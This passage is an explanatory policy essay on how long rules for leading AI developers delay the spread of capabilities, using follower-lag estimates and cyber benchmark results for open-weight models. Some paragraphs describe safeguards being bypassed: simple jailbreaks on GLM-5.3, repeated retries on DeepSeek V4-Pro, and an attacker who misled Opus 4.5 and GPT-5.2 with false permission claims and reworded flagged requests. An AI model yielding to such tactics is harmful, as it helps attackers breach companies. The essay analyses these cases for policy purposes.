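# How much time rules on the first AI developers buy before a capability spreads

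## The argument that early rules buy time

Many proposals for regulating advanced artificial intelligence (AI) put duties only on the few companies that build the most capable models. A company might have to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, report the results to a government, or keep the model from the public until some protection is in place. A *first-instance rule* is a duty of this kind that binds the developers who first reach a new level of AI capability, but not those who reach it later. The *frontier* is the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given time. Regulators worry most about abilities that would let a person with little skill do great damage, for instance by breaking into an electricity network or making a dangerous virus.

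But other developers catch up. A *follower* is a developer that reaches a capability after another developer has shown it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared the hacking ability of two Chinese models with that of the leading American ones. It reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the Chinese models trailed by four to seven months. A few weeks earlier, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the security writer Tom Uren (2026) had called the effort to keep dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". If others will match a capability within months and the rule does not bind them, the rule raises one company's costs without stopping the capability from spreading.

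The usual argument for regulating the first AI developers is that the rules give defenders time to prepare. How much time they give, and to whom, depends on how models reach their users.

### Closed models, open weights and safeguards

A follower can match a capability without making it available to everyone. People can use a *closed model* only through its developer, who can monitor requests and refuse them. Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, is an unusually strict example. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model on 7 April 2026 but did not intend to release the model to the public. It gave access to selected technology companies so that they could strengthen their defences before less careful developers built an equally capable model. Giving a model to selected users first, and to others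 later if at all, is called *staged access*.

Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model* (the numbers that make up the trained model), run them on their own machines and change them. The most relevant example here is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which came out about five months after Mythos Preview and has comparable hacking ability. Z.ai also used staged access, but for a much shorter time. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested its controls and let chosen security partners work with the model. Once weights are released, nobody can recall them, and people can run them unmonitored. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this makes misuse harder to prevent and to trace.

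*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as refusals, monitoring and account bans. Monitoring and bans require control over who uses the model, so a developer permanently loses them when it publishes the weights. Users who have the weights can often easily undo trained refusals. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, which failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic sells a competing product, but AISI had also met little resistance from earlier Chinese models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusal.

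But attackers can misuse closed models too. Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Attackers may therefore get some use out of a capability through the first developer's own product, well before another developer matches it.

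### The four claims

The argument that a first-instance rule buys time is a chain of four claims:

1. The rule reveals a capability earlier than would otherwise happen, or holds back its release.
2. Followers need time to match the capability.
3. Defenders can use that time.
4. The work they finish lowers the harm when the capability becomes widely available.

Anthropic combined early disclosure with a restricted release for Mythos Preview. In April it told the public what the model could do, but it let only chosen defenders use it. Anthropic made both choices voluntarily, so the episode is good evidence of what a delay can achieve but weaker evidence of what a law would add, since a law adds only what companies would not have done unasked.

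A rule adds most where a developer would otherwise keep quiet. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the British and American testing institutes examined models only before external release, so a capability that appeared in a company's internal work could catch governments off guard. The paper recommends that developers rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research.

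*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a formal model in which withholding an AI system slows only people who have no other route to a similar ability. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group might steal the weights, buy access through a middleman, use a comparable foreign model, or train a model on the stronger one's outputs (*distillation*). A small hospital can usually do none of this. Restriction can therefore delay the hospital longer than the attackers, giving attackers the head start that was meant for defenders. The standard reply is staged access, which gives selected defenders the model first, but this works only to the extent that those defenders resemble the ones attackers will target.

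Whether defenders can use the time depends on the kind of work. In computer security, a *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an *exploit* is working code that uses it to attack a system. If a model finds vulnerabilities, the extra months help defenders who fix them before attackers find the same flaws. Even then, the harm may not decrease, because there is a *patch gap*, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. A software company might publish a fix in May that a water utility doesn't install until the following spring.

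The argument fails if any one of its claims is false. Even with followers two years behind, a rule would achieve nothing if no one outside the first developer learned of the capability in that time.

### From embargoed flaws to adaptation buffers

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues at AI companies, universities and policy institutes, describes a "Proliferation Problem", in which the capabilities of the best models spread quickly through open release, reproduction and theft. It reports that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on a newly announced result within one to two years. Theft or leakage could spread a capability much faster. When Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, users posted them on public websites within a week.

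Anderljung and colleagues drew an analogy with security researchers, who embargo a flaw they find by keeping it secret for a while so that the affected company can release a patch. Similarly, the 2023 paper suggested, it may be prudent not to open-source the dangerous capabilities of frontier models until developers can show that safe deployment is feasible. The analogy is useful but loose. An embargo normally gives one company time to fix its own flaw, whereas thousands of organisations have to prepare for a new hacking ability, and none of them can fix it at the source. The proposal concentrated on standards, reporting and licences for developers, and included little on what those organisations should do.

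Later the same year, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why it makes sense to look to the first developers. As training becomes cheaper, more developers can reach a given level of performance, but the biggest spenders can also go further, so they tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. That gives governments a "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users, and Pilz and colleagues argued that society's defences depend on how long it lasts. They wanted the leading companies to share information so that governments could start work early. They also thought the period might be of little use in some cases. For example, even a very capable protein model might not find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

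By 2024 the emphasis had moved further towards preparation. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that limiting who has a capability gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They urged governments to work on adaptation as well, meaning reducing the harm expected once a capability has spread to a given extent.

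In 2025 Helen Toner combined these points in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, was arguing against a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to stop models that criminals or terrorists could misuse from spreading at all. Her objection depends on a distinction between two kinds of policy target.

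A *frontier target* is the best model of the day. A government can track how quickly AI is advancing by watching the few companies with the largest computing clusters, because only they can train that model. A *fixed-capability target* is the ability to do one harmful thing, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid. The first model that can do it may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching that model falls every year, and eventually a good home computer will be enough. Toner asks the reader to imagine nuclear weapons that needed less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that an indefinite ban on access would become more invasive and less effective over time.

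A first-instance rule acts on whoever is at the frontier, but the harm comes from a fixed capability that will spread beyond it. Toner connects the two with the *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can strengthen society's defences, with or without AI's help. She gives two ways to lengthen it. Limited restrictions, among which she counts the existing practice of keeping frontier models private, can delay wide availability. Better forecasting can let defenders know earlier what is coming. Toner does not promise that the buffer will be long enough, especially if AI advances very fast, and she excludes the danger of AI systems escaping human control from the argument.

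She and Uren both want governments to put their effort into securing systems, and both think a permanent ban is hopeless. They disagree about whether a delay of some months is worth the trouble of imposing it.

### Follower lag and adaptation buffer

Settling that disagreement requires measuring two periods of time. The *follower lag*, L, is the date a follower matches the capability minus the date the first model was released. The *adaptation buffer*, B, is the date the capability becomes widely available minus the date defenders learned of it.

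The lag L depends on which capability is tested. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to a model from December 2025 but similar in hacking to one from February 2026. Its lag was therefore about six months overall and about four in hacking. L also depends on which date counts as a match. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind announced the stronger Gopher in December 2021, nineteen months later. But DeepMind seems to have had Gopher by December 2020, so Anderljung and colleagues put the lag at seven months.

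The word "knew" makes B difficult, because defenders can know of a capability before any model has it. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

In an invented example, a developer releases a closed model in March that can write exploits for hospital software, and a follower matches it on 1 August, exactly five months after the release. L is therefore five months, but B can differ because it depends on events that L leaves out.

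| What happens | Defenders know | Widely available | L | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first developer warns hospitals' software suppliers two months before release. The follower keeps its model closed for two months, then publishes the weights. | 1 January | 1 October | 5 months | 9 months |
| The first developer overlooks the capability, and outside researchers find it in May. The follower publishes the weights as soon as it has matched the model. | 1 May | 1 August | 5 months | 3 months |
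| The first developer announces the capability at release. A month later attackers find a reliable way past its safeguards and share it. | 1 March | 1 April | 5 months | 1 month |

B can even be negative, if a developer publishes the weights and people discover only afterwards what the model can do. B equals L, plus the warning defenders get before the first release, plus the time from when the follower matches the capability to when it is widely available. Either of the last two terms can be negative, as in the second and third rows. Suppose a rule makes the first developer postpone its release by two months, but defenders learn of the capability on the same day as before and the follower's work is unaffected. L shrinks by two months, the warning grows by two months, and B stays the same. Postponement lengthens B only if it slows the follower, keeps a leaky product off the market, or lets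 someone find and report the capability sooner.

A long buffer is still only an opportunity. In Commey's model, selected defenders receive an AI model at once and the public receives it after τ years. The defenders finish protecting themselves at a random moment, at an average rate of μ per year, and a capable attacker obtains an equivalent model elsewhere at an average rate of λ per year. The head start is real only if the defenders finish before the attacker succeeds and before the window closes. The probability of that is

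$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers three months (λ = 4), a one-year window succeeds about 11% of the time, and an unlimited window would raise that only slightly, to one in nine. With Commey's baseline rates, under which defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. Those rates are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. The formula also treats protection as a single event, while real defenders fix some systems early and others late or never, so a window that fails by this test may still have given them time to fix many systems.

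## How far followers trail on general ability

The follower lag L makes up most of a typical adaptation buffer. Researchers have measured it most often for general ability, meaning a model's average performance across many kinds of task. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to ten months behind the best closed ones. Open-weight models are the natural followers to measure because their release makes a capability widely available. General ability is only a stand-in for the abilities that worry regulators.

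### How scores become months

Researchers measure how far a follower lags using *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions or tasks on which they can score every model. They find the first closed model that scored at least as high as the follower did at release, then count the time between the two release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this method with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines results from several hard benchmarks into one score out of 100. GLM-5.2 scored 51 when Z.ai released it in mid-June 2026. The first closed model to reach that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, so the lag was 3.4 months.

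Closed models' scores rise in jumps, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two closed models. The blogger scaling01 (2026) gives the dates of both in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* On one general scale, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, scored between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March), so it lagged by 4.4 to 5.3 months. Measuring the lag from the first closed model that scored at least as high always gives the smaller number.

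The choice of index matters more. Somebody has to pick the benchmarks and decide how much each one counts, and according to scaling01, coding problems and tasks for AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work on a computer) make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tries to avoid hand-picked weights with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI borrows a method from exam design called item response theory. It estimates how able each model is and, at the same time, how hard each benchmark is. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

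$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A statistical fit finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. On Anthropic's version of the scale, GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, has a difficulty of slightly under 130. Claude 3 Opus has slightly less ability than that, so the formula predicts a score just under 50%. Its actual score was 50.4%.

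This method can compare two models that have not taken all the same tests, and it gives a margin of error, but it still reduces each model to one number. The newsletter Interconnects complained that the Artificial Analysis index packs "far too many error bars, stories, and weaknesses into one metric", and the ECI solves only the problem of error bars. Kimi K3, for example, beat every other model in a ranking of web page design but trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

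### Estimates from 2023 to 2026

The earliest estimates of the lag, such as the one to two years Anderljung and colleagues gave in 2023, relied on the release dates of individual models. In late 2024, Ben Cottier, a researcher at Epoch AI, told TIME that the best open model was about a year behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, had matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out.

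The lag varied widely around that one-year figure. Epoch AI found a lag of 6 months on GPQA Diamond but 20 months on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which came within 2 percentage points of the best closed model, OpenAI's o3-mini, on a set of hard competition mathematics problems. Phi-4, an open model released a month earlier, had trailed OpenAI's o1 by 29 points.

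In October 2025 Epoch AI published its first average lag based on the ECI. It plotted the best open and closed scores over time and measured how many months apart the two lines reached each score. The average since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI rounded the average to three months.

The next estimate, in May 2026, was four months. This time, for each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model then available and looked for the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. To test significance, it recomputed the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and treated the open model as having plausibly caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of them.

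This is a generous rule, because a model that loses 94 comparisons out of 100 still counts as level. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher outright, the lag rose to six months. The gap in points implies a similar lag. On an average day the best closed model led by 8 ECI points, and Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is roughly seven months of progress at that rate. OpenAI took eight and a half months to cover about the same distance, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Four months is therefore better read as the time until the data no longer show a clear difference between the models, while reaching the closed model's level takes more like six or seven months.

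The move from three months to four is weak evidence that followers are falling further behind, because the two estimates count differently. A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind at release, but if nobody releases a better open model for two months, the best open model will then be 5.4 months behind. The May estimate counts the lag daily, so it includes these waiting periods, which the October method leaves out.

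Open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis index has fallen sharply. According to yaroslavvb, it was widest in December 2024, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 matched Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The smallest lag on record was 2.2 months, in April 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6. The lags cover only the 23 open models, out of 324 in the data, that set a new record for open models when they came out.

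Epoch AI's latest figure for the overall lag dates from May. The autumn entries in its *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, cover narrower abilities. On a visual reasoning test built on 60 photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, AI scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. In hacking, open models were six to seven months behind.

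### Why the estimates disagree

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis ran their own mix of benchmarks for *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, choosing a different set for each period. Their scores make it possible to compare several measures of the same follower. The two lags for DeepSeek V3 that are not from the Artificial Analysis index each measure the time between its release and that of the closed model with the nearest published scores.

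| Follower | Measure | Nearest closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Benchmark mix (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-4o | about 7.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | ECI (Epoch AI) | o1-mini | about 3.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's own tests | A model from December 2025 | about 6 |
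| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI (scaling01) | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |

Between DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K3, the lag on the Artificial Analysis index shrank from almost ten months to less than two. On the ECI it grew slightly, although Kimi K3's ECI score was preliminary and based on a handful of benchmarks. The two measures differ partly because the Artificial Analysis index uses today's hard benchmarks for every model. yaroslavvb warns that models from 2023 score so low on them that their order is unreliable, and models from 2024 probably have the same problem to a lesser degree. Chinese developers have also done especially well recently on the kinds of task the index emphasises. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI published for Kimi K3, 24 tested vision or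 agent work, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics tests among them.

The lag also depends on which followers are counted. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That average is about twice the average lag for open models of any nationality. For part of that time the leading open models were American, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

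#### Public and private tests

Anyone can read a public benchmark's questions, so they may leak into models' training data. Cloutier and colleagues describe how developers also raise public scores by building training exercises that closely imitate the benchmark's tasks. Private benchmarks make both leaks and imitation harder because their organisers keep the questions secret.

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on the nine public tests and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones. For most tests it set a threshold at every five percentage points. It then measured the time from the first closed model crossing a threshold to the first open model crossing it. OpenAI's o1-preview, for instance, crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.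 The estimates use about 110 such measurements.

The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower the models' scores. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and this could have helped its models cross thresholds early. Benchmarks also tend to include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold by luck.

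But even private tests may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers train on tasks that are easy to mark automatically, and those tasks also make convenient benchmarks. The biggest closed developers also learn more from paying customers. Kimi K3 outscores Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmark mix, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the software around it. Epoch AI says its four-month estimate of the lag may be too short, and one reason it gives is that followers do worse on private benchmarks.

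The private tests are probably the better guide to the adaptation buffer, since an attacker needs a model that works on systems it hasn't practised on. Four months is a cautious figure for planning defences, but the actual lag may be twice as long, so the figure may understate how much time a rule gains.

#### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones halves with each era of language models. They distinguish three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the first era, no open model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo for well over a year, until Llama 3.1 405B. The second era began with o1-preview in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 caught up after 8.5 months. The third, the era of agents, began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi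 K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months.

Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the third depends on which model starts the era. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, but Cloutier and colleagues start the era with Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If the era started with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time would have fallen by less than a third between the second era and the third.

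In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, by contrast, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. The lag measured by the ECI has changed little. The evidence for faster catching up therefore comes mostly from coding and agent tasks, where followers have concentrated their effort. Computer security draws on the same skills, so followers may catch up faster there too, but this evidence is a poor reason to expect every lag to halve again.

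### Three distortions in a measured lag

#### Models that leaders hold back

Lags are counted from the day the leader releases its model, but the leader has had the model for longer. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months (218 days) after it finished training the model. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The public got Claude Fable 5, a closely related model, on 9 June.

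The best developers' true lead is therefore longer than release dates suggest. In scaling01's view, this explains much of the excitement over Kimi K3, which looked close to the frontier in July partly because American companies were holding back stronger models while the legal position on hacking and biological risks was unclear. Followers also hold models back, though perhaps for less time, and scaling01 guesses that American companies' more thorough safety testing could add a month to the gap.

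Defenders can use this hidden lead to prepare only if the developer tells them about it, so a reporting rule could lengthen the buffer even if followers catch up just as fast.

#### Levels that nobody has matched yet

Researchers can compute a lag only after a follower has caught up. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. No open model had reached that score, so researchers could not yet compute the lag behind Claude Fable 5.

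Leaving out levels that open models have not yet matched makes the average lag too short. Suppose that closed models reach three new levels in January, April and July. An open model matches the first in May, after four months, and the second in September, after five. By the following March, eight months after the third, no open model has matched it. The two finished lags average 4.5 months. The third will be more than eight months, so the true average is at least about 5.7.

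The figures so far measure how long ago the frontier had the ability that followers have now. A regulator is usually worried about a capability that has just appeared, and so needs a forecast of how long followers will take to reach today's frontier. scaling01 made one for Mythos Preview. He converted its score on Anthropic's own index to the ECI, which put it at about 161, against 155.5 for Kimi K3. A straight line through the progress of Chinese models reaches 161 in early March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Separate lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reach it in late December 2026, about 8.6 and 8.8 months after the announcement.

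These are extrapolations from a small number of releases, and one unusually strong model could overturn them. Still, even the early end of the range for Z.ai, 6.6 months, is longer than Kimi K3's backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. GLM-5.3 matched the hacking ability of Mythos Preview after about five months, but this does not contradict the forecast, which is about overall ability.

#### Swings behind the average

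Llama 3.1 405B shows that an average can be a poor guide to a particular capability. When Meta released it in July 2024, its ECI score was level with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, released a month earlier. By Epoch AI's measure, there was no gap for seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini. Yet Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 only 16 months after GPT-4's release.

Both figures are right, because they answer different questions. Open models struggled for more than a year to reach the level of GPT-4, and then one release passed several levels at once. (In Epoch AI's ECI analysis, the slightly earlier DeepSeek-V2 was the first to match GPT-4, after about 14 months.) After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it took more than a year before anyone could download an equally capable model. After Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, it took a month. The average lag of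 3.5 months describes neither case, and nobody could have known in advance whether the wait would be long or short.

So a rule that requires defenders to be ready by a fixed date, say four months after a model's release, would sometimes leave them exposed and sometimes rush them unnecessarily.

### From a download to a home computer

A capability can be available for download long before an ordinary person can run it. The largest open models need far more memory than a home computer has. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even compressed to about half a byte each, they would fill the memory of 47 of the best gaming graphics cards.

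In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on just one such card, an NVIDIA RTX 5090 costing under $2,500, with frontier closed models to see how far the open models trailed. The card has just under 30 gibibytes (GiB) of usable memory. Epoch AI set aside about 6.6 GiB for the model to keep track of the text it is working on and 2 GiB for other software, which left room for a compressed model of at most 40 billion parameters.

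The small models trailed the frontier by an average of 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over seven months on GPQA Diamond and on a harder version of MMLU, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. In one typical case, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 reached 75%. On LM Arena, the small models were gaining 125 rating points a year, compared with 80 for the frontier.

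The practical lag is probably longer. Epoch AI notes that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks. The calculation also allows for only about 8,000 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of one). Models that reason at length can produce 20,000 tokens for one answer, which takes about 15 GiB of memory and leaves room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. An attack that needs hours of continuous agent work would be even harder to run at home. But someone willing to accept slow or slightly worse answers could fit a larger model on the same card.

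Either date can end the adaptation buffer, depending on the attacker. A criminal group with some money doesn't have to wait for small models, because it can rent powerful machines on the day the weights appear. It can also pay a hosting company to run the model. Hosting is already a large business, and Cloutier and colleagues report that one company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Unlike using a home computer, renting involves another business, which has payment records and may cut off a customer it catches.

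For a group with money, the buffer therefore ends when a comparable model can be downloaded, about four to ten months after the closed model's release according to the 2026 estimates. For a person with one graphics card, it ended six to twelve months after release according to the 2025 figures, and possibly later for long tasks. Both lags are measured from the closed model's release, so they should not be added together.

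## How far followers trail on hacking and biology

A regulator worried about attacks on power grids needs to know how far followers trail on hacking, because an average over many abilities can overstate or understate that lag. In CAISI's July 2026 tests, GLM-5.2's gap to the frontier varied widely by subject. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Claude Mythos Preview 93%, a difference within the margin of error. But matching the frontier on science questions doesn't help anyone break into a network. On PortBench, which tests rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%.

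Developers also choose which skills to train. Axios reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments specifically to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. A follower with less computing power than the leaders can put much of it into one skill and catch up there first. Hacking suits this approach because a program can easily check whether an exploit works, which is harder to do for advice about laboratory work.

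### Government tests in the summer of 2026

AISI measured hacking ability in two ways for its July analysis. Its *narrow tasks* each test one skill, such as attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. Of the 70 tasks, 18 need only a general technical background, 25 suit someone with one to three years in security, 19 suit three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. AISI gave each model five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then looked for closed models with about the same success rate and counted the months between the release dates.

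GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI's other test is a *cyber range*, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. The range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even when it was new.

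AISI treats the range as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has far fewer ranges. It also can't tell why GLM-5.2 stalled after keeping pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have been unable to keep a long plan going. The reason matters for forecasts because, if planning is the obstacle, the general work on agents that every large developer is doing would close the gap without special training in hacking.

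Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months in AISI's internal tests, so the gap seems to have narrowed by two or three months. The 2026 figure rests on two models, though. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a lag between the two, 5.7 months, for GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model. The study measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 had horizons of a little over three hours. Among models released since 2024, the horizon has doubled every 5.7 months, which makes it possible to convert a lag into a difference in ability. If the horizon doubles every D months, a follower that trails by L months has a horizon of

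$$H_{\text{follower}} = H_{\text{leader}} \times 2^{-L/D}$$

GLM-5's lag happens to equal the doubling time, so its horizon was about half the leaders'. A four-month lag would correspond to 61% of the leaders' horizon, and a seven-month lag to 43%.

Spending more on tokens can make up some of the difference. When the researchers gave GPT-5.3-Codex 10 million tokens to retry each task it had failed, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the recent pace, frontier models take about ten months to improve that much. An attacker with an older model and a bigger budget may therefore do as well as someone with a newer model, at least on tasks where persistence helps.

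Large token budgets cost less with open models. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual bills may have differed. A lag measured in months leaves out these price differences. Once an open model catches up, the capability is available without monitoring and may cost a fraction of what it did.

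In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had only caught up with models from before that jump, so AISI warned that their lags could not be used to predict whether followers would match it as quickly.

#### CAISI's tests and Kimi K3

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found that it matched Opus 4.6 in hacking. Its main benchmark was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 points per vulnerability. The lowest scores are for reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, and the highest are for *arbitrary code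 execution*, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. CAISI also used 285 hacking puzzles from a training platform.

| Model | ExploitBench points | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |

Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits but slightly behind it on the puzzles. Which model leads in hacking therefore depends on the test, and the lag measured for followers depends on which model is treated as the leader.

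UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model earned 32% of the points on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, whereas the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5.

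The institutes did not give the gap in months, but a lag of three to five months at release is a reasonable guess. Kimi K3's score of 32% lies between those of GLM-5.2, which was level with closed models from February, and GPT-5.5, which came out in April. The guess is rough because the institutes based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, which would matter to an attacker but is hidden by the average. Four publicly released closed models had already completed all the steps, and the best two did so in six and seven runs out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network has no staff watching for intruders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result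 is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-defended organisations.

### GLM-5.3 and the April jump

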